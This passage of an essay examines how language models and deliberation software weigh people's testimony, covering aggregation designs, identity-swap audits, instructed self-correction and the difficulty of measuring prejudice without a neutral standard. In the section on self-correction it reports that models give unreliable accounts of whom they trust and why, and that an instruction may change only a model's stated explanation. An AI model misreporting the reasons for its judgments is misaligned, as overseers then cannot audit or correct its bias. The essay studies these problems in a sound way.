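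The answer is clearer under the test for structural cases, which is whether a human reader acting for the same reasons would do the speaker an injustice. An official might be so anxious to avoid racial bias that he sets aside every report from a Black resident, though he thinks no ill of Black residents. A resident who saw her well water turn brown would have much the same complaint against him as against an official who thinks she is lying, since both disregard her evidence because of her race. Declining to assess speakers at different rates for different races is therefore testimonial injustice in the structural sense, even though it falls outside Fricker's central definition. Developers would miss it if they searched a model only for hostile associations.

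Fricker's advice to hearers could encourage the same mistake. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* she recommends that people who suspect themselves of prejudice give the speaker more credibility. If they can't tell how much the speaker deserves, they may look for more evidence or "simply reserve judgement". *Against Suspending Judgement in the Virtue of Testimonial Justice* (Veñegas, 2021) objects to reserving judgment. A person who does so can return to the question later, but a program that assigns 0.5 and finishes its calculation has already used that number in its result. If software can't assess a report, it would do better to mark it as unassessed and pass it to a human reader.

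### From colored chips to political views

The urn game removes nearly everything that makes real testimony hard to judge. The reporter's race has no bearing on the color of a chip, and the value of each report can be calculated. The prompt also makes the model rate the reporter before it uses the report, and asking for a numerical rating of a described person's honesty may itself cause some of the declines. Software that summarizes comments usually isn't asked for such a rating. When Kim and colleagues changed the names on public comments, they found no consistent effect of race on the summaries, although names signal race less strongly than the word "Black" does.

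*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with what seven models wrote when asked for bedtime stories, user profiles and English lessons. A model's results on the standard tests did not correspond to its bias in these realistic tasks. The models are now old and the study concerned a different bias, but it is a reason not to assume that Luna's 46 and 9 percent, which also come from an artificial test, would hold in a public consultation.

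Few people state their race when they comment on a power plant. Those who do are often writing about discrimination, where their identity is part of the evidence. If models decline to assess reports mainly when the writer states their race, complaints of unequal treatment would be affected most. A tester could check this prediction by giving a model conflicting accounts of an alleged incident of discrimination and recording whether each account changes its conclusion.

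When a system combines moral and political views, declining to assess a speaker would leave that person's view out of the count. If Black contributors made up 30 percent of a sample and the system dropped views at Luna's rates, they would make up only 20 percent of the views that remained. If Black contributors and the others disagreed about where to put the plant, the system would then misstate public opinion, even if it misjudged nobody's reasons. No experiment has yet shown that models drop opinions in this way, and the effect could differ by topic, since a model might include Black contributors more often on questions about race than on questions about chips. If it does happen, revealing the truth after each round won't correct it, because a moral view can't be checked against a chip.

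## Combining views without judging credibility

A designer who doesn't trust software to judge credibility could try to build a system that never has to. It could count everyone equally, hide who is speaking, handle each contribution separately, or let participants vote on the result. These designs take some judgments away from the software, but a person or another part of the software often makes them instead.

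### One person, one weight

The simplest design takes one answer from each participant, adds them up and reports the total. It doesn't rate anyone's reliability, so prejudice about whose word to trust can't affect the arithmetic.

Prejudice can still affect the steps before the arithmetic, such as choosing who takes part and which question to ask. If people write comments instead of ticking boxes, software has to turn each comment into a position before it can be counted, and any comment the software drops has zero weight regardless of the formula. Equal votes also pass on any prejudice the voters share, as happened when jurors with one vote each convicted Tom Robinson.

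Equal weighting loses accuracy when some people know much more than others. Suppose nine people vote on whether a valve leaked. Three work beside the valve and are right about such things 90 percent of the time, while the other six are guessing. If they all err independently, the majority is right 82 percent of the time, which is worse than asking any one of the workers. A vote among only the three workers would be right 97 percent of the time. The log-odds rule does equally well, because it gives the guessers a weight of zero.

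Large numbers can make up for a lack of knowledge. If 1,001 residents are each right only 55 percent of the time, again independently, their majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. Such results, called jury theorems, are the technical basis of arguments for the wisdom of crowds. Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the theorems' main metaphysical assumption is that one of the two answers is objectively correct. The theorems can therefore support an equal vote on whether a valve leaked, but not on whether jobs matter more than quiet nights, unless that question also has a correct answer. They also give little reason to trust the majority if most of the residents got their opinion from the same newspaper.

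### Hiding who is speaking

Another design deletes names, occupations and other identity cues, then processes the text as before. A model without information about whether a commenter is a street vendor or a financial analyst can't favor either of them because of their job. However, dialect remains in the text and can still hint at identity, and the system loses evidence it should use, such as the fact that someone who describes a hospital's night shift is a nurse there. An agency that discards identities completely also can't check whether its software treats some groups worse.

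Hiding identity can also make a system worse at representing people. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, predict how Americans voted in three presidential elections from each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For the 2020 election, with 5,141 voters, the researchers also removed one attribute at a time and compared each group's predicted Democratic vote share with the share its members reported.

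Removing race increased the average error for racial groups by about 40 percent in both models. Claude's prediction for Black voters had been within one point of the truth, but without race it was 18.5 points too low. Removing gender instead cut the largest error for a gender group by 42 percent in Claude and 22 percent in Llama. With gender in the profile, Claude had predicted a gap between men and women 3.6 times the real one. Removing education reduced Claude's error but made no significant difference to Llama's.

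A model can thus give too much weight to one label while another corrects errors it would otherwise make, and a designer can't tell which is which without a test. But predicting a vote is different from believing a report. Black and white Americans vote differently on average, whereas race has no bearing on whether someone saw brown water. Qi and colleagues' results are a reason to test a system that predicts opinions before hiding identity from it, but they don't justify showing names to a system that weighs reports of fact.

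### One contribution at a time

Software can also make a separate record of each contribution before combining them. Writing the final summary from these records instead of one long file reduced the effect of speaking order in summaries of European Parliament debates. Each commenter can also compare one short record with what they wrote.

The software still has to decide what goes into each record, which records make the same point, and which points get space in the summary. If a record misstates a comment, the later steps will repeat the error even if they treat every record fairly.

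How people are grouped can matter even if every record is accurate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. Software would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

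But suppose 100 of the residents share an unusual view. If the software seats one of them at each of the 100 tables, their view could lose at every table and never reach the second level. If it seats them together, they fill ten tables and send ten statements to the second level. The seating plan could determine whether the view appears in the result, even though it involves no judgment about anyone's credibility.

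### Generative social choice

Other designs let agreement among participants determine what appears in the result. On the platform Polis, people submit statements and vote on one another's. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) extended this idea in *Generative Social Choice* by having a language model write new statements and predict how each participant would rate them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) compared several such methods, and theirs was the only one with a proven guarantee of representation.

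The process starts with the written answers of n participants and produces a slate of k statements:

1. The model writes the statement that does best with its n/k strongest supporters, judged by the lowest rating among them.
2. The process adds that statement to the slate and assigns those n/k people to it.
3. It sets those people aside and repeats the first two steps with everyone else, until the slate has k statements.

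With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, requires a way to assign people to statements, with n/k people for each (rounded up or down), that leaves no group with a certain complaint. A group has the complaint if three things are true:

- It has at least n/k members.
- There is some possible statement that all of its members would rate at θ or higher, where θ is any chosen rating.
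- All of its members rate their assigned statement below θ.

Suppose a group had this complaint. When the process first assigned one of its members to a statement, the whole group was still available, so the statement its members favor would have earned a rating of at least θ from n/k people. The process chose the best statement by that measure, so everyone it assigned in that round, including the group's member, rated the chosen statement at θ or higher. This contradicts the complaint.

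The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not only those that participants submitted. It is otherwise modest. A group has no valid complaint if even one member is satisfied, and a group of 19 people out of 100 is not entitled to one of five statements.

The guarantee also assumes that the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose 20 immigrants in a town of 100 would all rate "Move the plant away from the houses" at 6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and "Keep the plant where it is, for the jobs" at 1. The model instead predicts ratings of 2 and 5, on the assumption that immigrants care mainly about work, so the process assigns them to the statement about jobs. Everyone counts equally, and according to the predicted ratings, a fifth of the slate represents a fifth of the town. But unless another statement on the slate suits them, these 20 people have the complaint that the guarantee is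 supposed to rule out.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as predictions get worse. Their theorem uses a limit on the prediction error that must hold for every person and every statement. A low average error is therefore not enough, because the limit must cover even the people whose views the model predicts least accurately.

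Fish and colleagues tested the predictions with 100 Americans who had written at length about abortion and rated five example statements. GPT-4o received each person's answers and four of the ratings, and its prediction of the fifth was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers then generated a slate, showed it to 100 new people, and assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The number was 78 when the same method was used with a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, so the elaborate process did only slightly better.

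Uncertain predictions could disadvantage some people. Fish and colleagues use the model's average prediction, so a participant whose views it can't infer may get a middling rating for every statement. Because the process assigns the people with the highest predicted ratings first, it tends to leave that participant until last, with whatever statement the final round produces. This is a milder form of what happens to a speaker when a model gives no assessment of them.

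For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a check that doesn't rely on predictions. Participants would vote on the slate and on statements other participants had written, and the organizers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group with a valid complaint. In the example, an immigrant could propose moving the plant and the other 19 could vote for it, which would reveal the error.

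Even perfect proportionality suits opinions better than evidence. Boehmer and colleagues measure a slate's length in words and hold that if nine people share a view and one disagrees, the nine should control nine tenths of that length. This rule is sensible for describing public opinion, but if one commenter in 900 saw her well water turn brown, it would give her only one word of a 900-word summary.

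### The Habermas Machine and AI delegates

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is designed to find a single statement that a whole group can accept. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time, then combines the predicted rankings. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves, criticize the winner, and rank a set of revisions. They make the final choice, but only among drafts already selected using predicted rankings.

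The experiments used groups of up to five people in the United Kingdom. More than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave those opinions extra weight. Sharoff points out that participants' own positions were nevertheless more likely to move toward the majority's.

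Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine is fair only if it predicts everyone's rankings equally well, and that language models may do worse with people who write in nonstandard English. The machine learned from the choices of 2,110 people, among whom those over 65 were underrepresented. It performed just as well with a representative sample of the population, but that doesn't show how well it performed for each group within the sample. Qi and colleagues found that overall results can hide large errors. Claude predicted 85 percent of individual votes correctly in 2020 and missed the overall Democratic share by only 3 points, yet its figure for Native American voters was 13.5 points too high. (There were only 89 of them, so the size of that error is uncertain.)

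Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, doubts that models can predict people's preferences on contested questions. Part of his evidence comes from 1,320 simulated discussions, each among five AI agents. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of opinion found in real citizens' assemblies. This is a strong argument against replacing an assembly with AI agents, but a weaker one against the Habermas Machine and generative social choice, which work from what each participant wrote. But predictions can be useful when few people have answered. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that, for samples below 30 percent, adding a model's predictions gave better estimates of collective preferences than the sample alone.

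Flechtner's other criticism is more damaging. A high ranking may show that the machine found wording everyone could accept, not that people considered one another's reasons. Suppose most of a group disbelieve the resident's report about her well because of who she is. They will prefer a statement that leaves her report out, and the machine will choose one if it predicts their preferences correctly, so more accurate predictions would only reproduce their prejudice more closely.

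Tessler and colleagues propose showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. Experience with Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, suggests that few people would. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions and ranks statements for them. Users can change any of this, but Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *Habermolt* that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their agent's opinions, or may never have looked at them.

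Opinions that the agents wrote without consulting their users were also more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649), although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. If agents use the model's own opinion when their notes contain too little, giving each agent an equal vote in effect gives that model many votes.

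### Whether people are owed an equal say

The democratic case for equal weights doesn't depend on everyone being equally reliable. A public decision binds people whether or not they agree with it, and giving more power to those who know better subjects everyone else to their judgment. The philosopher Estlund compares a right against such treatment to the right against paternalism, under which people generally may not interfere in other adults' choices just to save them from mistakes.

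People also disagree, often reasonably, about who knows better. Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, describe this as one of two standard objections to giving the competent more political power. The objection is especially serious where prejudice influences opinions about competence. Herbert Greenleaf, for example, would have ranked his own judgment above Marge's. Equal votes protect people whether or not others find them credible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965.

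The case against equal weights starts with the people whom wrong decisions harm. A child who drinks contaminated water is not helped by the whole town having had an equal say in whether it was safe. Because policy matters so much, Landa and Pevnick accept that leaving decisions to particularly competent citizens would be desirable, other things being equal. Estlund also sees a difficulty in his own comparison. A "competence gap" can justify paternalism toward children, so a wide enough gap between adults might justify unequal power.

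Equal weights can work against victims of testimonial injustice. An equal vote among Marge, Greenleaf and Ripley would clear Ripley of murder by two to one, even though Marge has the evidence of the rings. Counting her as one vote in three gives her less credibility than that evidence supports.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply most clearly to different questions. Everyone who lives near the plant has a claim to an equal say about whether its jobs are worth the noise. When people report whether the well water turned brown, they have a claim to a fair assessment of their reports, which equal weights don't provide. A system could therefore count preferences equally and investigate factual reports separately. The two would be hard to separate completely, because one comment often contains both and people's preferences depend on which facts they accept. If nobody believes a resident's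 report about her well, she may have an equal vote and still lose because her neighbors vote assuming the water is clean.

### Where the judgments go

| Design | Judgment the software no longer makes | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | How reliable each participant is | Who takes part, and what position each comment expresses |
| Hidden identity | What a stated name, group or job implies about credibility | What dialect, style and content imply |
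| Separate records | Which parts of a long file deserve attention | What to put in each record, and how to group and select the records |
| Participants' own votes | Which of the statements on offer belong in the result | Whether participants believe one another |
| Predicted votes | Which statements belong in the result, apart from predicted support | What each participant would endorse; participants' own prejudices also remain |

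Moving a judgment can still be an improvement if the new one is easier to check. A participant can say whether a system predicted her opinion correctly, even though nobody may ever establish what color the water was on a particular day. An auditor could ask a random sample from each group to rate the statements, then compare their answers with the predictions. The auditor should record the direction of the errors as well as their size, because errors in the same direction across a group shift the result, while random ones tend to cancel out. This audit doesn't require judging who is reliable. It would show that the model had misjudged what the 20 immigrants wanted, but not whether their neighbors had believed them.

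## Asking the system to correct itself

Any system that combines factual reports needs someone or something to judge how far to believe them. If that judge may be prejudiced, one response is to ask it to correct itself. Fricker recommends self-correction to human hearers, and developers attempt something similar when they instruct a language model to avoid bias.

### What a hearer needs for the corrective virtue

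Fricker calls her remedy the virtue of testimonial justice. In a passage quoted in Carmona's *Engaging Epistemically with the Other* (2022), she advises a hearer who suspects prejudice to raise the speaker's credibility to the level it would have had without it. If the hearer can't tell what that level is, she can make her judgment more tentative or suspend it. If she has to reach a verdict, she may be able to look for more evidence.

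With practice, the correction can become a habit, and it can also happen without deliberate effort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who dislikes the way a stranger speaks but stops disliking it as the two become friends. Fricker expects most people to have the virtue only in part, because the prejudices around them keep changing.

To correct a prejudice deliberately, a hearer must detect it, know its direction and estimate its size. Suppose a hearer treats a resident as 60 percent reliable when the evidence supports 80 percent. In the log-odds formula, the resident gets a weight of 0.41 instead of 1.39, so the hearer should add 0.98. Adding half as much raises the estimate only to 71 percent, and adding twice as much raises it to 91. A hearer who already had the correct estimate of 80 percent, but adds 0.98 because she wrongly suspects herself of prejudice, also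 ends up at 91 percent. If the prejudice inflates credibility, raising it further makes things worse, as it would for the man in Lackey's example, whom people already treat as an authority on drugs because he is Black.

### Sherman's objection and the replies to it

Sherman (2016), in *There's No Justice*, doubts that anyone could have the virtue of testimonial justice, and argues that even if people could, Fricker's account is a poor guide to avoiding injustice. Madva (2019), in *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue*, quotes Sherman's central claim that "your own present judgments will always seem correct to you". For example, if Greenleaf had thought he was giving Marge too little credit, he would already have given her more. Sherman predicts that reflection is more likely to entrench a biased judgment than to undermine it.

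A general policy of raising women's credibility wouldn't solve the problem, because Greenleaf would still have to decide when to raise it and by how much. In *Becoming Less Unreasonable*, Alfano (2015) expects people to correct too little, because they tend to stop too soon when adjusting an estimate from a starting point. People can also overcorrect, particularly if they apply a fixed adjustment to judgments that were sound.

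Experiments on other kinds of bias give Sherman some support. A 1994 review by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, quoted by Econlib (2010), found that making people aware of a possible bias sometimes removed it and sometimes left them adjusting too little. *The smell of bias* reports three studies with 333 undergraduates. When the researchers told students that something had biased them, they corrected their judgments in every condition. When the researchers told them to correct only if they sensed a bias, they did so when its source was obvious but not when it was subtle. Prejudice about speakers is often subtle, so many hearers would probably fail to notice it.

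Madva replies that Sherman is wrong to say "always". He says many people notice a conflict between their commitment to equality and their immediate reactions, and cites an earlier reply to Sherman, *Intuition, Judgment, and the Space Between* (Davidson and Kelly, 2015). He also describes training that changes the reactions themselves. In one program, participants see a Black man's face with the words "Arrived at work an hour late" and choose between two explanations, that a power cut reset his alarm or that he is irresponsible. The training made stereotypes come to mind less readily, though Madva would like to see such studies repeated with larger samples.

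In a Hungarian study Madva cites, young adults spent twenty minutes playing an online game as a member of the Roma minority. At least a month later, they still reported much less prejudice against Roma. Madva acknowledges that the study didn't directly test whether they believed Roma testimony. He also points out that people often learn afterwards that someone they doubted was right. This feedback is good training for judging credibility, but people get it only when the truth comes out.

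Other replies rely less on introspection. Alfano recommends having friends who will challenge a biased remark and choosing surroundings that make bias less likely. He also suggests learning from the faults of people one resembles and admires by asking "What mistake would my dad make?"

Carmona recommends talking more with the speaker. In her example, a physics teacher named Magan is about to give a low grade to Neetu, the only girl in the class, because he thinks she has not understood her team's project. He asks her a question that only someone who understood the whole project could answer, and she answers it well. Her answer gives him better evidence, so he doesn't have to detect his prejudice or estimate its size. He then decides to question every student before grading team projects.

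Sydney Keough takes a more formal approach in an abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference. Keough recommends a rule in which the conversation alone determines the hearer's new probability for the claim, so two hearers who began with very different opinions would finish with the same one. The hearer doesn't have to calculate how far her earlier opinion misled her, but she still has to choose the new probability, and prejudice may affect how she hears the conversation.

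These replies make a good case that people can become less prejudiced. But the most convincing methods rely on outside information, such as a friend's challenge or Neetu's answer. The replies don't show that a hearer can tell by introspection how much credibility to restore.

### Anderson's case for changing institutions

Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, argues that individual virtue is important but that the systems for gathering and assessing testimony also need to be just. Her argument depends on three mechanisms that can produce unfair results even when each hearer behaves innocently. Schlüter (2021), in *Resisting Epistemic Injustices*, explains them as follows:

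- Hearers use signs of credibility such as academic degrees and "correct" pronunciation, and disadvantaged groups have less access to the education that provides them.
- People tend to trust members of their own group more than outsiders.
- People who spend time together come to interpret the world in similar ways, so an outsider's account may make little sense to them.

Segregation turns these ordinary tendencies into injustice, because the people who run courts and universities mostly deal with others like themselves. Telling them to watch for prejudice may achieve nothing, since they may be using a sensible rule and have no prejudice to find. Anderson's remedy is integration, in which different groups work and live together as equals.

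Schlüter objects that disadvantaged people have often needed places of their own, where they could question prevailing ideas out of sight of those with power over them. In *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"* (2012), Christman largely agrees with Anderson but thinks institutional reforms also depend on individual attitudes. He cites affirmative action in the United States, where many white people's resentment and lack of support have made the policies less effective. Madva similarly asks how such reforms could happen unless many citizens first came to doubt their own judgments. Fricker herself writes in *Replies to Alcoff, Goldberg, and Hookway on Epistemic Injustice* (2010) that structural mechanisms have an essential role alongside individual virtue.

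Anderson's argument is even stronger for software, because a developer can change a procedure without persuading the model that the change is fair. When the European Parliament debates were summarized in steps, speaking order had less effect, but an instruction to give speakers equal attention made no significant difference. Christman's concern still applies to the people involved, since officials who regard a check on their software as a formality may approve whatever the software produces.

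### What models do when instructed to avoid bias

Ganguli and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of instructed correction, reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested models that ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and that had received different amounts of training on human preferences. They asked questions in three ways: alone, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with that instruction plus a request to reason in writing before answering.

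One set of questions describes two people, such as a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. When the text doesn't say, the unbiased answer is that there is no way to know. The instruction to avoid bias strongly reduced the models' use of stereotypes, especially in larger models with more preference training. Models began to correct themselves when instructed at about 22 billion parameters, though *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later found this ability in smaller models.

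In another experiment, the models decided whether a student should be allowed to take a law class, and the researchers varied the student's race. Without instructions to disregard race and to reason before deciding, the largest model favored white students by 3 percentage points. With those instructions, it overcorrected and favored Black students by 7 points.

These models are now obsolete, but the experiments still show why a system that does well on a bias test may not weigh testimony well. The best answer to the question about the phone is to draw no conclusion, but a system that drew no conclusion from the resident's report about her well would discard evidence. The law-class experiment is closer to an identity-swap audit, and in that experiment the instruction replaced one racial gap with a larger one in the opposite direction.

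A later study, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024), examined models' behavior and internal states and reached a more negative conclusion. It found that the models were not morally sensitive and did not use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves. This is compatible with Ganguli and colleagues' results, because a model can follow an instruction to give neutral answers even if it cannot recognize which of its answers were biased. The students who received a definite warning in *The smell of bias* were in a similar position, since the researchers had detected the bias for them.

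More recent models also give unreliable accounts of whom they trust and why, as Schuster and colleagues' conflicting tables and Arnold and colleagues' urn game showed. This is a serious problem for self-critique, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. If the written reasons omit what actually influenced the answer, a review of those reasons will find nothing to correct. The reviewer may also have the same fault, since it is the same model, whereas Alfano's friend is useful because a friend can notice what the speaker has missed.

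Asking a model about the case may work better than asking it about its own motives. For example, a developer could have the model first decide whether a commenter's job has a bearing on the color of her water. A similar step helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But just mentioning identity can backfire, as it did with two models when Kondapally and colleagues named the dialects in the prompt.

A developer can also avoid relying on the model to correct itself. A program can run an identity-swap audit on each report, hold back any result that depends on a name, and send that result to an official. The surrounding procedure then catches the problem, as Anderson would recommend.

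### Suspending judgment when a result is due

A human hearer who suspends judgment can return to the question later, as Greenleaf could by asking the police about the rings. But if a system has to produce a result at once, suspending judgment means giving the speaker's report a weight of zero.

Take again the five residents and the engineer who disagree about whether waste reached the wells, all of them right 80 percent of the time. This time the system rates the engineer correctly but treats each resident as only 60 percent reliable. The result depends on how it handles the prejudice:

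| What the system does about the residents' ratings | Weight of each resident | Probability it gives the residents' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them at 60 percent | 0.41 | 65% |
| Makes half the correction needed | 0.90 | 96% |
| Makes the full correction | 1.39 | 99.6% |
| Makes twice the correction needed | 2.37 | over 99.9% |
| Suspends judgment | 0 | 20% |

Suspending judgment is worse here than leaving the prejudice alone. At 60 percent, the residents' reports together still outweigh the engineer's, but at zero they have no influence and the system adopts the engineer's answer. Arnold and colleagues' warning that reports are not always accurate increased the number of reporters Luna declined to assess, which pushed it toward this last row.

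Suspending judgment does help a speaker whose rating is below 50 percent. A juror who thinks Robinson is right only 30 percent of the time treats his testimony as evidence against what he says, with a weight of −0.85. Setting that weight to zero would at least stop his testimony from counting against him.

Overcorrection looks harmless in the table only because five residents agree. If a single resident disagreed with the engineer, the two answers should be equally likely. After a double correction, the system would give the resident's answer a probability of 73 percent and wrong the engineer instead of the resident.

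Fricker's advice for a hearer who must reach a verdict is more useful to a designer than her advice to suspend judgment. Consultation software could ask commenters what they saw, when they saw it and whether anyone else was there. It should ask this of everyone who reports that kind of fact, as Magan decided to question every student. If it asked only the people whose reports it rated less credible, they would have to do extra work to be believed.

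### When an instruction changes the judgment

Instructions are most likely to help when the developer can describe the desired output and check for it. For example, if a model is told to include a commenter's main reason in its summary, an official can compare the summary with the comment to see whether it did. The official can't check in the same way whether the model followed an instruction to give the commenter the credibility she deserves, and that instruction also requires the model to identify the prejudice and work out its direction and size.

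A developer can test an instruction about credibility by running an identity-swap audit with and without it. Suppose the resident's report conflicts with another one, and without her report the system gives each answer a probability of 50 percent. With her report, her answer gets 75 percent when she is described as a financial analyst and 65 percent when she is described as a street vendor. The developer then adds an instruction to disregard occupation. If both figures come out near 75, the instruction has removed the gap and her report still counts. If both fall to 50, the gap has closed only because her report no longer has any effect. If they stay at 75 and 65 while the system's explanation is that her job played no part, the instruction has changed only the explanation.

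An instruction that passes this test may stop the model from discounting a "street vendor" but not a speaker with a particular dialect or surname, so the developer should repeat the test with cues that the instruction doesn't mention. The test should also include statements from people whose jobs are relevant to what they say. A nurse's report about her own ward should still carry more weight than a banker's, and an instruction that makes the model weigh them equally has removed useful evidence as well as prejudice.

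## Correcting prejudice without a neutral reference standard

Even when an instruction makes a model treat two speakers alike, the designer must still decide how much the model should believe each of them. That decision requires a neutral reference standard, which is a measure, not shaped by the prejudice being tested, of how much credibility speakers deserve. Such a standard is hard to get from human discourse because the people who recorded which claims were true were often the same people who decided whom to believe.

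### Two worlds with the same record

In two hypothetical worlds, people give immigrants' factual reports a credibility of 0.6 and everyone else's 0.8. In the first world, immigrants are right 60 percent of the time, so people judge them correctly. In the second, they are right 80 percent of the time, like everyone else, and prejudice lowers their credibility by 0.2. A model that learns credibility from how people responded to one another's claims would learn 0.6 for immigrants in both worlds.

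Official records may not help, because they can look the same in both worlds. Suppose officials accept 60 percent of immigrants' complaints and close the other 40 percent as unfounded. In the first world, all of these decisions could be correct. In the second, even if every complaint they accept is true, half of those they close are also true.

Econometricians call this an identification problem. Two explanations predict the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) uses the term for the related difficulty of working out the truth from people's opinions alone.

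A designer can't avoid the problem by leaving the figures as they are, because in the second world that gives each immigrant's report a log-odds weight of 0.41 when it deserves 1.39. Giving everyone equal credibility isn't safe either, because in the first world it would give immigrants' reports more than three times the weight they deserve. A designer who insists that a speaker's origin must never change the result has in effect assumed the second world. That assumption is reasonable for the color of well water, since being an immigrant doesn't affect anyone's eyesight. But it comes from general knowledge of how people learn things, not from the record of who believed whom.

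Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez argue that even unprejudiced hearers may differ over how much to believe a speaker. Their argument is strongest for single conversations. When a speaker makes many yes-or-no claims, a definite share of them is true, even if no one can measure it.

The second world can also turn into the first. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019) cites theory and evidence that stereotypes can become self-fulfilling. If officials ignore immigrants' reports for years, immigrants may stop taking photographs and writing down dates, and the accuracy of their reports may fall to 60 percent. A perfect measurement would then show that people judge that accuracy correctly, but not that earlier prejudice had lowered it.

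### Agreement within the group

One way to break the tie is to measure how often immigrants agree with one another. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with reliability q, agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

q² + (1 − q)².

Two immigrants agree with probability 0.52 in the first world and 0.68 in the second. If an agency asked 100 such questions, each to a different pair of immigrants, it would expect 52 and 68 agreements respectively. If it inferred the second world whenever more than 60 pairs agreed, it would be right about 95 percent of the time. The calculation compares immigrants only with each other, so a hostile majority can't lower their score as it does in majority-based estimates of reliability.

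The formula gives the same result for q and 1 − q. On yes-or-no questions, people who are wrong 80 percent of the time agree 68 percent of the time, just as people who are right 80 percent of the time do. The agency therefore has to assume that immigrants are right more often than wrong. This is plausible for their own tap water, but less plausible for a subject on which somebody has misled them.

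Independence is a riskier assumption. Suppose that in the first world, on a third of the questions, both members of a pair repeat the same newspaper, which is right 60 percent of the time. Each member's reliability is still 0.6, but the probability that they agree rises to 0.68, so the agency would wrongly conclude that it was in the second world.

Shared experience can have the same effect. Neighbors who all visited the river the day after a flood may agree that it is always brown. The agency can reduce this risk by choosing people from different streets, questioning them separately and asking how they know.

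Agreement can't settle whose moral views are more reliable. Two people with the same upbringing may agree that a plan is unfair whether or not it is, so a high rate of agreement could reflect their upbringing rather than moral insight.

### From checkable claims to moral ones

Some reports can be checked against the facts. If the agency tests the water in a random sample of wells and finds that immigrants' reports were right 80 percent of the time, it is in the second world. A system that treats those reports as 60 percent reliable then has a measured deficit of 0.98 in log odds.

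Economists face a similar problem when they try to explain why employers treat a group worse. The employers may have accurate beliefs about the group, have inaccurate ones, or dislike it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg that tries to separate these causes using data on what evaluators do. In the model, giving evaluators more accurate information about an individual's performance reduces discrimination that comes from beliefs, but not necessarily discrimination that comes from dislike.

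The direction in which estimates change distinguishes the two worlds, but that result doesn't, because people act on their beliefs in both. When beliefs about a group are accurate, some members turn out better than expected and others worse, so the average estimate stays the same as evidence accumulates. If the average estimate of immigrants' reliability rises from 0.6 toward 0.8 as people see the results of water tests, the initial estimate was too low.

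The choice of claims to check can bias the comparison. If inspectors test only the wells of immigrants who seem especially convincing, those immigrants may be right 80 percent of the time even in the first world. An agency that relied on these tests would correct for a prejudice that didn't exist, so inspectors have to choose wells at random.

Prejudice against moral views is harder to correct, because no test can check them as revealing the chips did in the urn game. A designer could instead apply the deficit measured for factual reports to moral judgments. If prejudice takes 0.98 off immigrants' factual reports, the designer could add 0.98 to the weight that the system gives their moral judgments. Fricker's idea of a tracker prejudice supports this step, because such a prejudice would probably affect both kinds of claim, though not necessarily equally.

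The designer can at least find out whether the deficit is similar across topics that people can check. If it is close to 1 for reports about wells, rents, traffic and school meals, the designer can reasonably expect a similar deficit for a complaint about fairness. If it is 0.98 for wells, 0.1 for bus times and negative for another topic, the designer has no single figure to apply to the complaint.

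Measuring prejudice on checkable claims fails when the prejudice concerns only one other kind of claim. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested accepted women's word for a date of birth, and Herbert Greenleaf might well have accepted Marge's. A designer who measured Greenleaf's prejudice on dates would find none and would leave his view of "female intuition" uncorrected. A better test would use checkable claims that involve the same stereotype as the moral claim. For the complaint that it is unfair to put every plant next to the poorest part of town, the designer could use the claim about where earlier plants went.

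AI researchers have tested a similar step, from easy tasks with known answers to harder tasks without them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether a statement is true. They trained it on statements comparing the sizes of numbers, then applied it to harder material.

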